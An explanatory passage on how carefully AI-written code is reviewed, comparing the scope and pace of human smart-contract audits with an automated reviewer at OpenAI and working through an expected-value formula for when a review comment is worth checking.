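How much attention each piece of code receives may matter as much as who wrote it. OpenZeppelin's *Across Protocol V5 Bridging System Audit* (2026) covered four pull requests from July 6 to July 22. The final report lists 19 issues, none rated critical or high. At that pace, one audit team would need more than a thousand years to review the pull requests that the Codex reviewer was handling in a single day. Most of those were probably much smaller than the audited ones, but even a team working a hundred times faster would need over a decade.

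Halborn's *Contracts V2 Updates*, an audit for the lending protocol Moonwell, also covered only listed files and versions. It excluded later changes, external libraries and "financial-related attacks". Some audits take days rather than weeks, and Halborn assigned one engineer to another Moonwell contract for three days.

There is less evidence on how carefully people review AI-written code. Kahn and Hastings assume that office workers use scripts like theirs without security review. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. At OpenAI, every pull request gets at least an automatic review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

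The stakes also affect how many false alarms are worth checking. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers tend to bypass a noisy tool. They judge a possible comment by a formula:

expected value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, checking it breaks even when 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 37.5%. If the comment concerns a contract holding a lot of money, and a correct one saves the equivalent of 6,000 minutes, the break-even chance falls to about 0.5%.

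Giving the same model different instructions in the two settings can therefore make sense, as in Airbnb's test. Recall could then be lower on everyday changes even if the model recognized flaws equally well in both kinds of code.

Later bug fixes to everyday code also provide some evidence of what reviewers missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer of OpenAI's accepted pull requests have needed such fixes. The reviewer may be catching more flaws before release, but the models that write the code were also improving, and counting later fixes doesn't separate the two effects.
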